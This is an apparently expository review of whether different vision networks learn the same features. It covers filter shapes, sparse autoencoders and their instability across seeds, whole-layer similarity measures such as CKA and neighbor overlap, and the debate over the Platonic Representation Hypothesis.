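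The bump blurs its input. Its first derivative subtracts one side of the input from the other, so it responds to edges, and its second derivative responds to thin lines. The 2025 study modeled eight such filters, called "master key filters," with idealized mathematical versions. ConvNeXt-based networks that used these versions performed almost as well as networks with fully learned filters.

*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports a narrower regularity in more designs. In MobileNetV1, V2 and V3, ShuffleNetV2, ReXNet and the EfficientNets, the depthwise filters in layers that reduce resolution usually resemble Gaussian blurs. Blurring is useful there because shrinking an image without blurring it first turns fine texture into false patterns.

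This is the nearest thing so far to a small periodic table. The list is short and ordered, since each shape is the derivative of the previous one. It also has a basis in scale-space theory, which concerns how to describe an image at different levels of detail. Decades before these networks existed, mathematicians working on that theory derived the Gaussian and its derivatives from general principles as the natural filters for the first stage of vision, although they did not predict that the same shapes would appear in later layers.

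However, the list covers only networks with depthwise filters, which AlexNet, VGG, the original Inception network and standard vision transformers don't use. Also, only a limited number of smooth shapes can fit in a small filter, so a convincing comparison would report how untrained filters cluster when sorted in the same way.

Filters with the same shape can detect different features, because what a filter detects also depends on its input. Applied to a map of brightness, a horizontal derivative detects vertical edges. Applied to the output of a fur detector, the same filter detects the left and right borders of a furry region. Two networks could therefore use the same eight shapes throughout and have no features in common beyond the first few layers. If idealized filters work almost as well as learned ones, most of the difference between two networks' features must come from the weights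 that mix the filters' outputs, which a comparison of filter shapes leaves out.

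## Comparing features recovered by sparse autoencoders

Matching single neurons can miss features in superposition. Suppose one network represents cars with a single neuron and another spreads the same feature evenly over 20. If cars account for 5 percent of the variance in each of those 20 neurons, each one correlates with the first network's car neuron at only $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. But if the rest of their activity is uncorrelated across neurons, the sum of all 20 correlates with the car neuron at about 0.72, because the responses to cars add up while the rest partly cancels out.

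In a real network, nobody knows in advance which neurons to add or how to weight them. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions automatically.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a model that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is the list of activations $a$ that a layer produces at one position of an image. The *encoder* turns this list into $m$ scores, one for each entry of a *dictionary* of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$. A selection step called *top-K* keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The model then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions that remain, each multiplied by its score:

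$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(a-b)\big), \qquad \hat a = \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\, d_k$$

For example, with $K = 2$ and scores of 0.2, 3.1, 0.1 and 1.4, the model keeps the second and fourth scores and outputs $3.1\,d_2 + 1.4\,d_4$. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the constants $b$ and the dictionary to minimize the reconstruction error $\|a - \hat a\|$ over millions of activations.

The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Without a limit on the number of active entries, the autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly from meaningless directions. With the limit, it can rebuild activations accurately only if a few entries are enough for each image patch. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the network stores many features but activates only a few at a time, the best entries should be the network's own features, though this is not guaranteed.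 Some autoencoders replace top-K with an *L1 penalty*, which adds the sum of all the scores to the error. This discourages activity but lets the number of active entries vary.

### Curve detectors hidden among InceptionV1's neurons

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the network's first five layers. The autoencoders filled gaps in the curve family and also split up neurons that Olah's team had found hard to interpret. For example, neuron 44 in the second layer, which the team had been unable to classify, was split into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, for color contrast and for complex edge patterns.

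Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries: one detector for each of the two curves, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve entry's strongest activations shrank and those of the single-curve entries grew. This supports the view that the neuron holds two curve features in superposition. It also means the list of features depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

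The search at first covered only one of the parallel branches of mixed3b, because Gorton assumed that each feature would lie within one branch. An autoencoder later trained on the whole layer showed that even the feature most specific to the branch with 5×5 filters has only about 80 percent of its positively weighted neurons there. Curve detectors are among the features most concentrated in a single branch, so they are an easier case than most. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of superposition across layers, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer can't fully capture.

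Gorton offers these results as examples, not as a systematic survey, and they all come from one network.

### One dictionary for three networks

Researchers can't directly compare the dictionaries of two networks, because each entry is a combination of one network's own neurons. They could compare when the entries fire, as they do with neurons. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one autoencoder on three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from captions, like CLIP) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, here called ViT. All three are transformers, so the comparison varies the objective and the training data much more than the architecture.

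Each network has its own encoder and its own dictionary of 6,144 directions, but the numbering of the entries is common to all three. A training step works as follows:

1. Pick one network at random and encode its activations for a batch of images.
2. Use this code to rebuild the activations of all three networks for the same image patches, each with its own dictionary.
3. Add up the three errors and adjust the chosen network's encoder and dictionary to reduce the total.

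If network $i$ supplies the code, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\|A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}\big)\,D^{(j)}\big\|$$

where $A^{(j)}$ holds the activations of network $j$, $D^{(j)}$ is its dictionary, and $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder of network $i$, including top-K. Suppose that entry 12 stands for dog faces when DINOv2 supplies the code. The same dictionaries also have to work when SigLIP supplies it, so training pushes entry 12 toward dog faces there too.

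The resulting entries include the colors yellow and blue, thin, wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group. They come from each network's final layer, so they provide little evidence about whether the networks build these features in the same way.

The code from one network carries some information about the others, but not much. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a universal autoencoder of this kind as a baseline for their own method. They measured reconstruction by $R^2$, which is 1 when reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always guessing the average. The universal autoencoder scored 0.61 when it reconstructed a network's activations from that network's own code, and 0.20 when it used another network's code. An ordinary autoencoder trained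 on one network scored 0.71.

### How evenly and how often entries fire together

Thasarathan and colleagues measured universality in two ways. *Firing entropy* shows whether an entry fires equally often in all the networks. If $p_i$ is the share of the entry's firings that come from network $i$, then for three networks

$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The result is 1 if the firings are divided evenly among the three networks and 0 if they all come from one. An entry that fires equally often in two networks and never in the third scores $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$. The scores peak at 1, with over 1,000 entries, and again at about 0.6, which Thasarathan and colleagues interpret as entries that favor two networks. Very few entries score below 0.2.

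Entropy depends only on how often an entry fires. An entry could fire on 1,000 patches in each network and score a perfect 1 even if it responded to curves in DINOv2 and to fur in SigLIP. The *co-fire proportion* addresses this. For a given network, it is the share of an entry's firings that happen on patches where the entry fires in all three networks:

$$\mathrm{CFP}_i = \frac{\text{patches on which the entry fires in all three networks}}{\text{patches on which it fires in network } i}$$

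When an entry fires in DINOv2, it also fires in both ViT and SigLIP 27 percent of the time on average. The corresponding figure is 33 percent for entries firing in ViT and 34 percent for those firing in SigLIP. These rates are far above chance. If an entry fired independently on 1 percent of patches in each network, only 0.01 percent of its firings in one network would coincide with firings in both others.

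The most important entries agree more often, though the paper's figures for them differ. About the first 100 entries co-fire 50 to 80 percent of the time according to the text, while the first 200 co-fire 60 to 80 percent of the time according to a figure caption. Either way, the high-agreement group makes up only about 2 or 3 percent of the dictionary.

An entry's importance is measured by its *energy*, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. The correlation between energy and the number of co-fires is 0.63 overall and 0.89 among entries with more than 1,000 co-fires. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are highly universal.

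Part of this correlation may come from how it was measured, because co-fire counts and energy both tend to rise with how often an entry fires. Suppose one entry fires on 10,000 patches and another on 100, equally strongly, and each co-fires 30 percent of the time. They are equally universal, but the first has 3,000 co-fires and the second has 30. The first also has 100 times the average activation, and so 10,000 times the energy if their directions are equally long. Comparing energy with the co-fire proportion is fairer, and the proportion does decline as entries become less important. But the study of 162 models found almost no relation between how consistently a dimension recurs and how much it contributes, so the link between importance and universality remains uncertain.

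Some of the low-entropy entries fire only for DINOv2. They respond to lines that converge toward a vanishing point, to tilted scenes, to objects at different depths and to the top faces of boxes. SigLIP has an entry for star shapes that also fires for the printed word "star". The networks' training may explain both results. DINOv2 is trained to produce matching outputs for different views of an image, which should favor geometry, and SigLIP learns from captions, which connect images with words. This explanation came after the observation, but researchers could test it by training the same transformer on the same images with each objective.

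### Whether joint training creates the agreement

The main objection to this method is that joint training favors shared entries. Suppose the code has room for one more active entry. A dog-face entry would reduce the error by 1.5 units in each of the three networks, and a perspective entry would reduce it by 3 units in DINOv2 and not at all in the others. An autoencoder trained only on DINOv2 would use the perspective entry, but the universal autoencoder would use the dog-face entry because it reduces the total error by 4.5 units rather than 3. Finding few entries specific to one network therefore doesn't show that the networks have few such features.

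Thasarathan and colleagues compared the universal dictionary with autoencoders trained separately on each network. They paired the entries one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine between the two directions was above 0.5. The match rate was 23 percent for SigLIP, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 38 percent for ViT, compared with zero for random directions. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that universal training preserves a meaningful share of each network's concepts and discovers shared ones that separate training may miss. Entries that co-fire often tend to match better. The 1,000 that co-fire most have an average cosine of 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP.

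A skeptic would note that 62 to 77 percent of entries have no match. Some of these may be compromises, directions that help rebuild three networks at once but that no single network uses as a feature. The standard for a match is also lenient, since a cosine of 0.5 means the two directions are 60 degrees apart.

Joint training can't create all of the agreement, though. If a code computed from one network helps to predict another network's activations on new images, the first network must contain the relevant information. But an entry that detects fur in SigLIP and dogs in DINOv2 would also help with this prediction. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) note in *SPARC* that entries aligned by their statistics may still represent different concepts.

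Images generated to excite the same entry in each network show some such differences. For the entry labeled "curves", the curves that most excite DINOv2 are larger than those that most excite the other two networks. The "brown grass" images for some networks also contain birds.

Newer methods enforce more agreement between networks. SPARC sums each entry's scores across all the networks, then keeps the same top entries for every network. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied it to DINO and to CLIP's image and text networks, and it reached an overlap score of 0.80. A universal autoencoder scored 0.22, and only 45.3 percent of its entries ever fired in all three networks. SPARC's rule prevents an entry from being in use for one network and dead for another, so much of its higher agreement comes from the design of the method rather than from the networks.

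SPARC also seems to carry more information from one network to another. In Zhu and Luo's comparison, it reconstructed one network's activations from another's code with an $R^2$ of 0.41, about twice the universal autoencoder's 0.20. The networks therefore have more in common than the universal autoencoder's score indicates.

Zhu and Luo's own method uses one common dictionary for all the networks and a private dictionary for each. For DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, the common dictionary alone gives an average $R^2$ of 0.54, and adding the private ones raises it only to 0.60. The training loss encourages sharing, because it includes a separate penalty for whatever the common dictionary fails to rebuild and another for networks that activate different common entries. The scores therefore don't show that nine tenths of what these networks represent is shared. Zhu and Luo also acknowledge that the division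 between common and private is sensitive to a setting for which there is no principled choice.

Their test on CLIP, which was not among the training networks, is more informative. They froze the common dictionary and trained only a private dictionary for CLIP and a linear map from CLIP's activations into the common one. The common part still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Repeating this with an untrained network in place of CLIP would help show how much of the score comes from the flexibility of the linear map.

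### Different dictionaries from the same network

If an autoencoder gives a different dictionary each time it is trained, a mismatch with the universal dictionary is hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether this happens with language models. They trained pairs of top-K autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder weights and dictionary direction both matched those of a single entry in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

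For Pythia-160M, a small language model, only 42 percent of the entries in a dictionary of about 32,000 were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30 percent were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a complete list of the features it uses.

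Vision networks have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and other vision networks with four seeds each. They measured stability as the average cosine between the entries of two dictionaries, $D$ and $D'$, under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \cos\big(d_k,\ d'_{\pi(k)}\big)$$

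Top-K autoencoders with 2,000 entries scored 0.54 on DINOv2, and autoencoders with an L1 penalty scored 0.71. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning that roughly half of the concepts return and the other half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every entry returned as a direction 60 degrees from its original one.

These scores make the low match for the universal autoencoder look less damaging. For DINOv2, Thasarathan and colleagues summarize the match with the area under a curve, which is 0.36, compared with 0.13 for random directions. If the curve gives the share of entries above each cosine, this area is the average cosine. With 0.13 as the null baseline and 0.54 as the stability ceiling, the score is

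$$\frac{0.36 - 0.13}{0.54 - 0.13} \approx 0.56$$

so the universal dictionary gets more than halfway from chance to the agreement between two ordinary runs. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used dictionaries of different sizes. But it suggests that much of the mismatch comes from ordinary instability instead of joint training.

### Attempts to stabilize the dictionary

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem from the mathematics of sparse representation to argue that instability is not inevitable. Under the theorem, two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if three conditions hold: both rebuild the same data perfectly with at most $K$ active entries, no two such combinations within a dictionary give the same result, and the data include enough different combinations.

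Real autoencoders do not meet these conditions. Their reconstructions have errors, and the theorem's guarantee requires $K\binom{m}{K}^2$ examples. With a dictionary of $m = 16$ entries and $K = 3$ active at a time, that is 940,800 examples, and with 6,144 entries it is more than $10^{21}$. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a simulation with 16 known features and only 50,000 examples, top-K autoencoders recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for autoencoders that use a penalty.

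Song and colleagues' top-K autoencoders reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between runs on real language-model activations. Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent is the share of entries above a threshold, not an average, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the two studies differ on which type of autoencoder is more stable. Top-K did better in the simulation, where the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were features. Autoencoders with a penalty were more stable in Paulo and Belrose's experiments and on DINOv2, where nobody knows the right dictionary size.

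Fel and colleagues found another way to improve stability. They require each dictionary entry to be close to a weighted average of real activations, which they first condense into 32,000 cluster centers:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Here $C$ holds the centers, each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation. On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93, while reconstruction $R^2$ fell only from 0.895 to 0.893.

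However, a high stability score does not show that a method is right, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would score 1. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centers are fixed and each dictionary entry starts at one of them. If all runs use the same centers, they also start with the same dictionary, so changing the random seed has less effect. Song and colleagues raise a different concern, that the constraint may limit what the dictionary can represent.

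Fel and colleagues found better evidence for the method in a test with known answers. They made collages of four objects, such as different kinds of gems, and checked whether each kind of object had a dictionary entry that fired when it was present. For DINOv2, accuracy was 94 percent with the constraint and 81 percent for an ordinary top-K autoencoder. The constraint therefore seems to help the autoencoder find real objects, at least in simple images where researchers can match the dictionary size to the number of objects.

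### How features split as the dictionary grows

For photographs in general, no such number is available, and the size of the dictionary affects which features appear. In *feature splitting*, several specific entries in a larger dictionary replace one general entry in a smaller one. For example, a small dictionary might have one entry for fur, and a larger one might have separate entries for dog fur and cat fur. The limit on active entries encourages this, because describing a furry dog with "dog" and "fur" uses two of the $K$ places, while "dog fur" uses only one. A model can save that place if its dictionary has room for the combined entry.

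A specific entry can also keep a general one from firing on some of the cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from earlier work on language models, in which an entry for words that start with L may fail to fire on "lion" because another entry already covers that word. The equivalent in a vision network would be a boundary detector that doesn't fire wherever a detector for furry boundaries does. Its correlation with a boundary detector in another network would be low, even if both networks represent boundaries in the same way.

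Larger dictionaries also agree less from one seed to the next, so researchers can't assume that another run would divide fur in the same way. If the divisions were always the same, splitting would matter less, because a catalogue could list dog fur and cat fur under fur. Thasarathan and colleagues set the universal autoencoder's 6,144 entries at eight times the width of the networks' layers, so the number is not an estimate of how many features the three networks have.

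### What an unstable dictionary means for a catalogue

Instability would be a minor problem if every run drew its entries at random from the same finite list, because researchers could repeat the training until nothing new appeared. Paulo and Belrose's results for nine seeds argue against this. If each entry had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in any other run, the chance that it was missing from all eight other runs would be

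$$(1-0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1 percent. In fact, about 35 percent of the entries appeared in only one of the nine autoencoders. Some entries therefore return in nearly every run, while many others are rare or unique. The share of unique entries fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the curve that fit best leveled off above zero. If vision networks behave the same way, a catalogue that accepts every entry from every run may never be complete, even for a single network.

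The recurring entries are better candidates for a catalogue. They tend to fire more often and be easier to describe. But Paulo and Belrose found that many entries that rarely recur also have clear descriptions, so these are not just noise. A feature missing from one network's dictionary may still be present in the network, and another run might find it.

Some of the instability may also come from treating members of a continuous family as separate features. One run might place its curve detectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and another at 15, 45 and 75. Their individual features would match poorly, although both dictionaries describe the same family. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a feature's stability across seeds to how crowded it is by neighboring features, and such a link could arise if runs divide families at different points. A catalogue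 of whole families would be less sensitive to these differences than a list of single directions.

To compare networks, researchers could train several autoencoders on each network, keep the entries or families that recur, and then look for counterparts to those in the other networks. They could also retrain the universal autoencoder with new seeds and count how many of its roughly 1,000 evenly firing entries reappear.

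## Similar representations without identical features

To match neurons or dictionary entries, researchers first have to choose a set of directions in each network, and the result depends on that choice. They can avoid making this choice by comparing only which images each layer represents as similar. Suppose a layer produces nearly the same activations for two photographs of terriers and very different ones for a photograph of a teapot. Researchers don't need to know which neurons are responsible to check whether a layer in another network groups the three photographs the same way.

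### Two ways to compare whole layers

Suppose researchers show $n$ images to networks A and B and record the activations in one layer of each. Within each network, for every pair of images $i$ and $j$, they multiply the two images' activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. The sum $K_{ij}$ is large when the same neurons are strongly active for both images. These sums form an $n \times n$ table for each network, regardless of how many neurons its layer has.

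*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how well two such tables agree. It first centers each table so that every row and column averages zero, written $\bar K$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other and 0 if they are unrelated.

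*Nearest-neighbor overlap* uses less of the information. For each image $i$, researchers find the set $N_k(i)$ of the $k$ images whose activations are closest to its own, once in each network, and calculate the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and four of a typical image's ten neighbors are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.4. The overlap doesn't depend on how far away the neighbors are or how the images outside the two sets are arranged.

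### Why a score of 1 does not imply shared neurons

Consider two features, fur and curves, that vary independently and with equal variance. Network A has one neuron for each, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. Network B has the same information rotated by 45 degrees:

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

A photograph with fur but no curves gives activations of $(1, 0)$ in A and $(0.71, -0.71)$ in B. One with curves but no fur gives $(0, 1)$ in A and $(0.71, 0.71)$ in B. The distance between the two photographs is 1.41 in both networks, and a rotation preserves all other distances. CKA and neighbor overlap are therefore both exactly 1.

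But network B has no fur neuron. Its first neuron responds equally to fur and curves, and its second responds to curves and is inhibited by fur. Each neuron's correlation with its best partner in the other network is only $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$. The mismatch grows with the number of features. If a rotation spreads sixteen features evenly over sixteen neurons, the best correlation falls to 0.25, while CKA stays at 1. (A layer that replaces negative values with zero could not output $-0.71$, but adding a constant to the neuron solves this without changing any distance.)

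Conversely, two networks can have perfectly matched neurons and still get a lower CKA score because one represents a feature more strongly. In the table below, $f$, $g$ and $h$ are independent features with equal variance, and the scores are the values CKA approaches as the number of images grows.

| Neurons in A | Neurons in B | Best correlation of each neuron | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ and $g$ | $f$ and $g$, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 |
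| $f$ and $g$ | $f$ and $3g$ | 1 and 1 | 0.78 |
| $f$ and $3g$ | $f$ and $3h$ | 1 and 0 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the networks share one of their two features, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each layer, so it has almost no effect on the score. A catalogue should list $f$ as a shared feature in all three cases, but CKA cannot be used to determine whether $f$ belongs there.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

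In 2024, Huh and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to support a much broader claim than universality among vision networks. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is that as networks become more capable, they converge toward a common statistical model of reality, even if their objectives, training data and types of input differ.

Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from pairs of vision and language models. They gave a set of photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then measured how many nearest neighbors the two models had in common for each photograph and its caption. For example, the models agree about a beach photograph if the vision model places it near other beach photographs and the language model places its caption near the captions of those same photographs. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models have more neighbors in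 common.

Such a result provides little evidence about curve detectors. A caption might mention a dog on a beach, but not the orientation of every contour, and the two models' representations can match only on what both the photograph and the caption convey. High overlap is therefore evidence that the models represent similar content at the level people use to describe pictures.

### How width and depth inflate the scores

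In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Larger models tend to have more neurons per layer and more layers, and each raises similarity scores even between unrelated networks.

Width matters because of chance correlations. With a limited number of images, any two neurons correlate slightly by accident, and CKA adds up these accidents over all pairs of neurons. Gröger and colleagues derived that the score for unrelated layers grows in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of neurons and $n$ the number of images. For purely random activations in two layers of equal width, it works out at about

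$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 images, this gives about 0.09 for layers of 100 neurons and 0.5 for layers of 1,000. Real activations vary along fewer independent directions than random ones, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still raises scores more for wide networks. The chance level for neighbor overlap doesn't depend on width. It is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,000 images.

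Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which tends to be higher by chance when the networks are deeper because there are more pairs to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound on this inflation that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the bound is about a quarter higher for the 48-layer networks.

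To correct for both effects, they shuffled the images in one network many times and used a high percentile of the resulting scores as the null threshold. They then rescaled the original score so that anything at or below this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If the original score was a maximum over layers, they also took the maximum over layers after each shuffle, so the threshold includes the advantage of choosing from many layers.

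After this correction, CKA and other measures that depend on all distances at once largely stopped growing with model size. Neighbor overlap between vision and language models still increased, but the distances to those neighbors did not become more similar across models. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

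### Neighbors, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The two results might therefore differ entirely because of how the measures treat distances, rather than because of locality.

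They separated the two by adding a global measure that ignores distances. A *minimum spanning tree* connects all $n$ images with $n-1$ links in such a way that the total length of the links is as small as possible. You and colleagues built one tree for each network and counted the links that appear in both. They also made stricter versions of the tree and neighbor measures, in which a shared link counts less the more its length differs between the networks:

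$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's lengths in networks A and B, each relative to the typical spread of distances in that network, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance for differences between them. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half when $\tau$ is 1 and for practically nothing when $\tau$ is 0.01.

For vision and language models, agreement on both neighbors and tree links generally rose with model capacity, even after calibration. When the researchers required distances to match more closely, both locally and globally, agreement weakened and rose less with capacity. Models that process video and text showed the same pattern. These results led You and colleagues to conclude that models converge on how examples relate to one another, at both local and global scales, and much less on the distances between them.

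Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned how global the tree measure is. Every minimum spanning tree links each image to its nearest neighbor. In the pairs of models they examined, these links made up about 88 percent of the links two trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbor overlap with $k=1$. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that the number of these shared links grows with model size.

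Shi and colleagues also disputed the finding that global convergence disappears. For LLaMA-1, a family of language models, calibrating the maximum CKA over layers changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of each model alone, because the chance level of the maximum rises as a model's activations vary along more directions. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

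Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbor overlap collapses as the set of test images grows. Shi and colleagues trace at least part of this drop to keeping the number of neighbors fixed. The ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent of 1,000 photographs but the closest 0.01 percent of 100,000, so the networks have to agree on much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the number of images, overlap stayed nearly stable, although their test with features from vision models was exploratory.

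These disagreements are mostly about whether larger models agree *more*. A periodic table of features depends on how much current networks agree and whether their features match. Agreement could be high or low even if it doesn't increase with model size. Networks could also share features while agreeing only weakly on distances. In the second row of the table above, two networks have exactly the same features, but their distances differ because one represents a feature three times as strongly.

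### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* starts from the similarities among images, as CKA does, but then breaks them down into parts that people can inspect. Its 162 models include 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. The researchers used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection designed to cover a wide range of objects, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 categories. The method works as follows:

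1. Record the activations of the second-to-last layer for every photograph, and convert the distance between each pair of photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1.
2. Give every photograph 50 nonnegative numbers, chosen so that multiplying the lists of two photographs entry by entry and adding up the products comes as close as possible to their similarity. In matrix form, $S \approx WW^{\top}$ with $W \ge 0$.
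3. Treat each of the 50 columns of $W$ as a *dimension*. One dimension might have high values for photographs of food and low values for everything else.
4. Pair the dimensions of every two models one to one, so as to maximize the total squared cosine between partners, and average each dimension's score over the 161 other models.
5. Shuffle the photographs 1,000 times to find the level that unrelated dimensions reach, and rescale the scores so that this level becomes zero.

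Networks A and B in the rotation example would produce the same table of similarities, so this method would treat them as identical. A dimension is therefore a pattern in how a model groups photographs, and it need not correspond to any neuron or direction in the layer. The dimensions are meaningful because the numbers in $W$ must be nonnegative. Rotating the columns of $W$ leaves the similarities unchanged, but most rotations would make some of the numbers negative, so the requirement rules them out.

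The scores reach at most 0.54, against a median ceiling of 0.84. Squaring the cosine makes them look lower than the scores in the autoencoder studies, since a cosine of 0.7 becomes 0.49, but the average over all dimensions was still only 0.196. The ceiling is also high because the researchers reran only the factorization of each model. They note that retraining the model itself would probably lower it.

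One-to-one pairing could miss some agreement, for example if one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for birds and mammals. But allowing several dimensions to be paired with the same one hardly changed the results. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, and the average rose by 0.012.

The dimensions of untrained networks had little in common with those of trained models, with an average score of 0.047, compared with 0.030 for random noise. But untrained networks of 79 different architectures scored 0.223 among themselves, slightly more than the trained models did. Agreement at this level can therefore arise without learning, presumably because different architectures process the same photographs in partly similar ways. The low score between trained and untrained networks shows that training replaces these common dimensions with others. What the new dimensions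 have in common is more relevant to universality than the average amount of agreement.

### What the shared dimensions represent

The researchers chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. Participants decided whether the photographs shared an object or concept (semantic), an appearance such as color or shape (visual), both, or neither.

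The label "neither" was given to 78 percent of the least universal dimensions but only 4 percent of the most universal, 80 percent of which were semantic or mixed. Two fairly universal dimensions were one for prepared food, with a score of 0.30, and one for green plants, with a score of 0.29. A dimension for round objects such as dials and wheels scored 0.15, and one with no recognizable theme scored 0.01.

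A typical participant chose the majority label about two thirds of the time, and "both" was the least reliable category. But the main result does not depend on these judgments, because the researchers also tested how well they could predict each dimension from the meanings of the objects' names and, separately, from image statistics such as color, contrast and edges. Dimensions that were easier to predict from meaning tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62 or 0.68 depending on how the researchers represented meaning. Predictability from image statistics did not correlate with universality.

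The variation within and between categories points the same way. If a dimension represents "dog," its values should differ between dogs and teapots but not much among the 12 photographs of dogs. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, differences between categories accounted for about 78 percent of the variance. In the least universal tenth, about 71 percent of the variance was within categories. (One figure caption in the paper attributes both percentages to variance within categories, but the main text gives the figures as they appear here, and only these fit the positive correlation of 0.63 between universality and consistency within categories.)

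Some dimensions may seem specific to one model only because the method cannot recover them reliably. When the researchers repeated the factorization of the same model, the agreement for individual dimensions ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. A dimension near the bottom of that range can hardly score high on universality, and it may well look meaningless to people. Comparing only dimensions with similar agreement across repeats would show how much of the relationship between universality and interpretability remains.

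### Whether the design of the network matters

The researchers also averaged each model's 50 scores and looked for properties that make a model more universal. The averages were almost unrelated to the number of weights (a correlation of 0.08) or to accuracy on ImageNet. This is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, according to which more capable models should agree more with each other. Each model's average covers all the other models, including weak ones, so two large models could agree closely and still have ordinary averages.

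Among 64 models trained on ImageNet labels, the researchers found no significant difference in average score between convolutional networks, transformers and two rarer designs. This alone does not show that the designs lead to the same dimensions, because convolutional networks might agree mainly with one another, and transformers likewise. That is less likely given that when the researchers scored each model only against models of other designs, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the original ones.

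The training task clearly affected how universal the dimensions were in one group of 25 ResNet-50 networks, which were all trained on the same images but each on a different task. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, while those trained on two-dimensional image tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal ones. Average universality scores for the groups of tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the full set of models.

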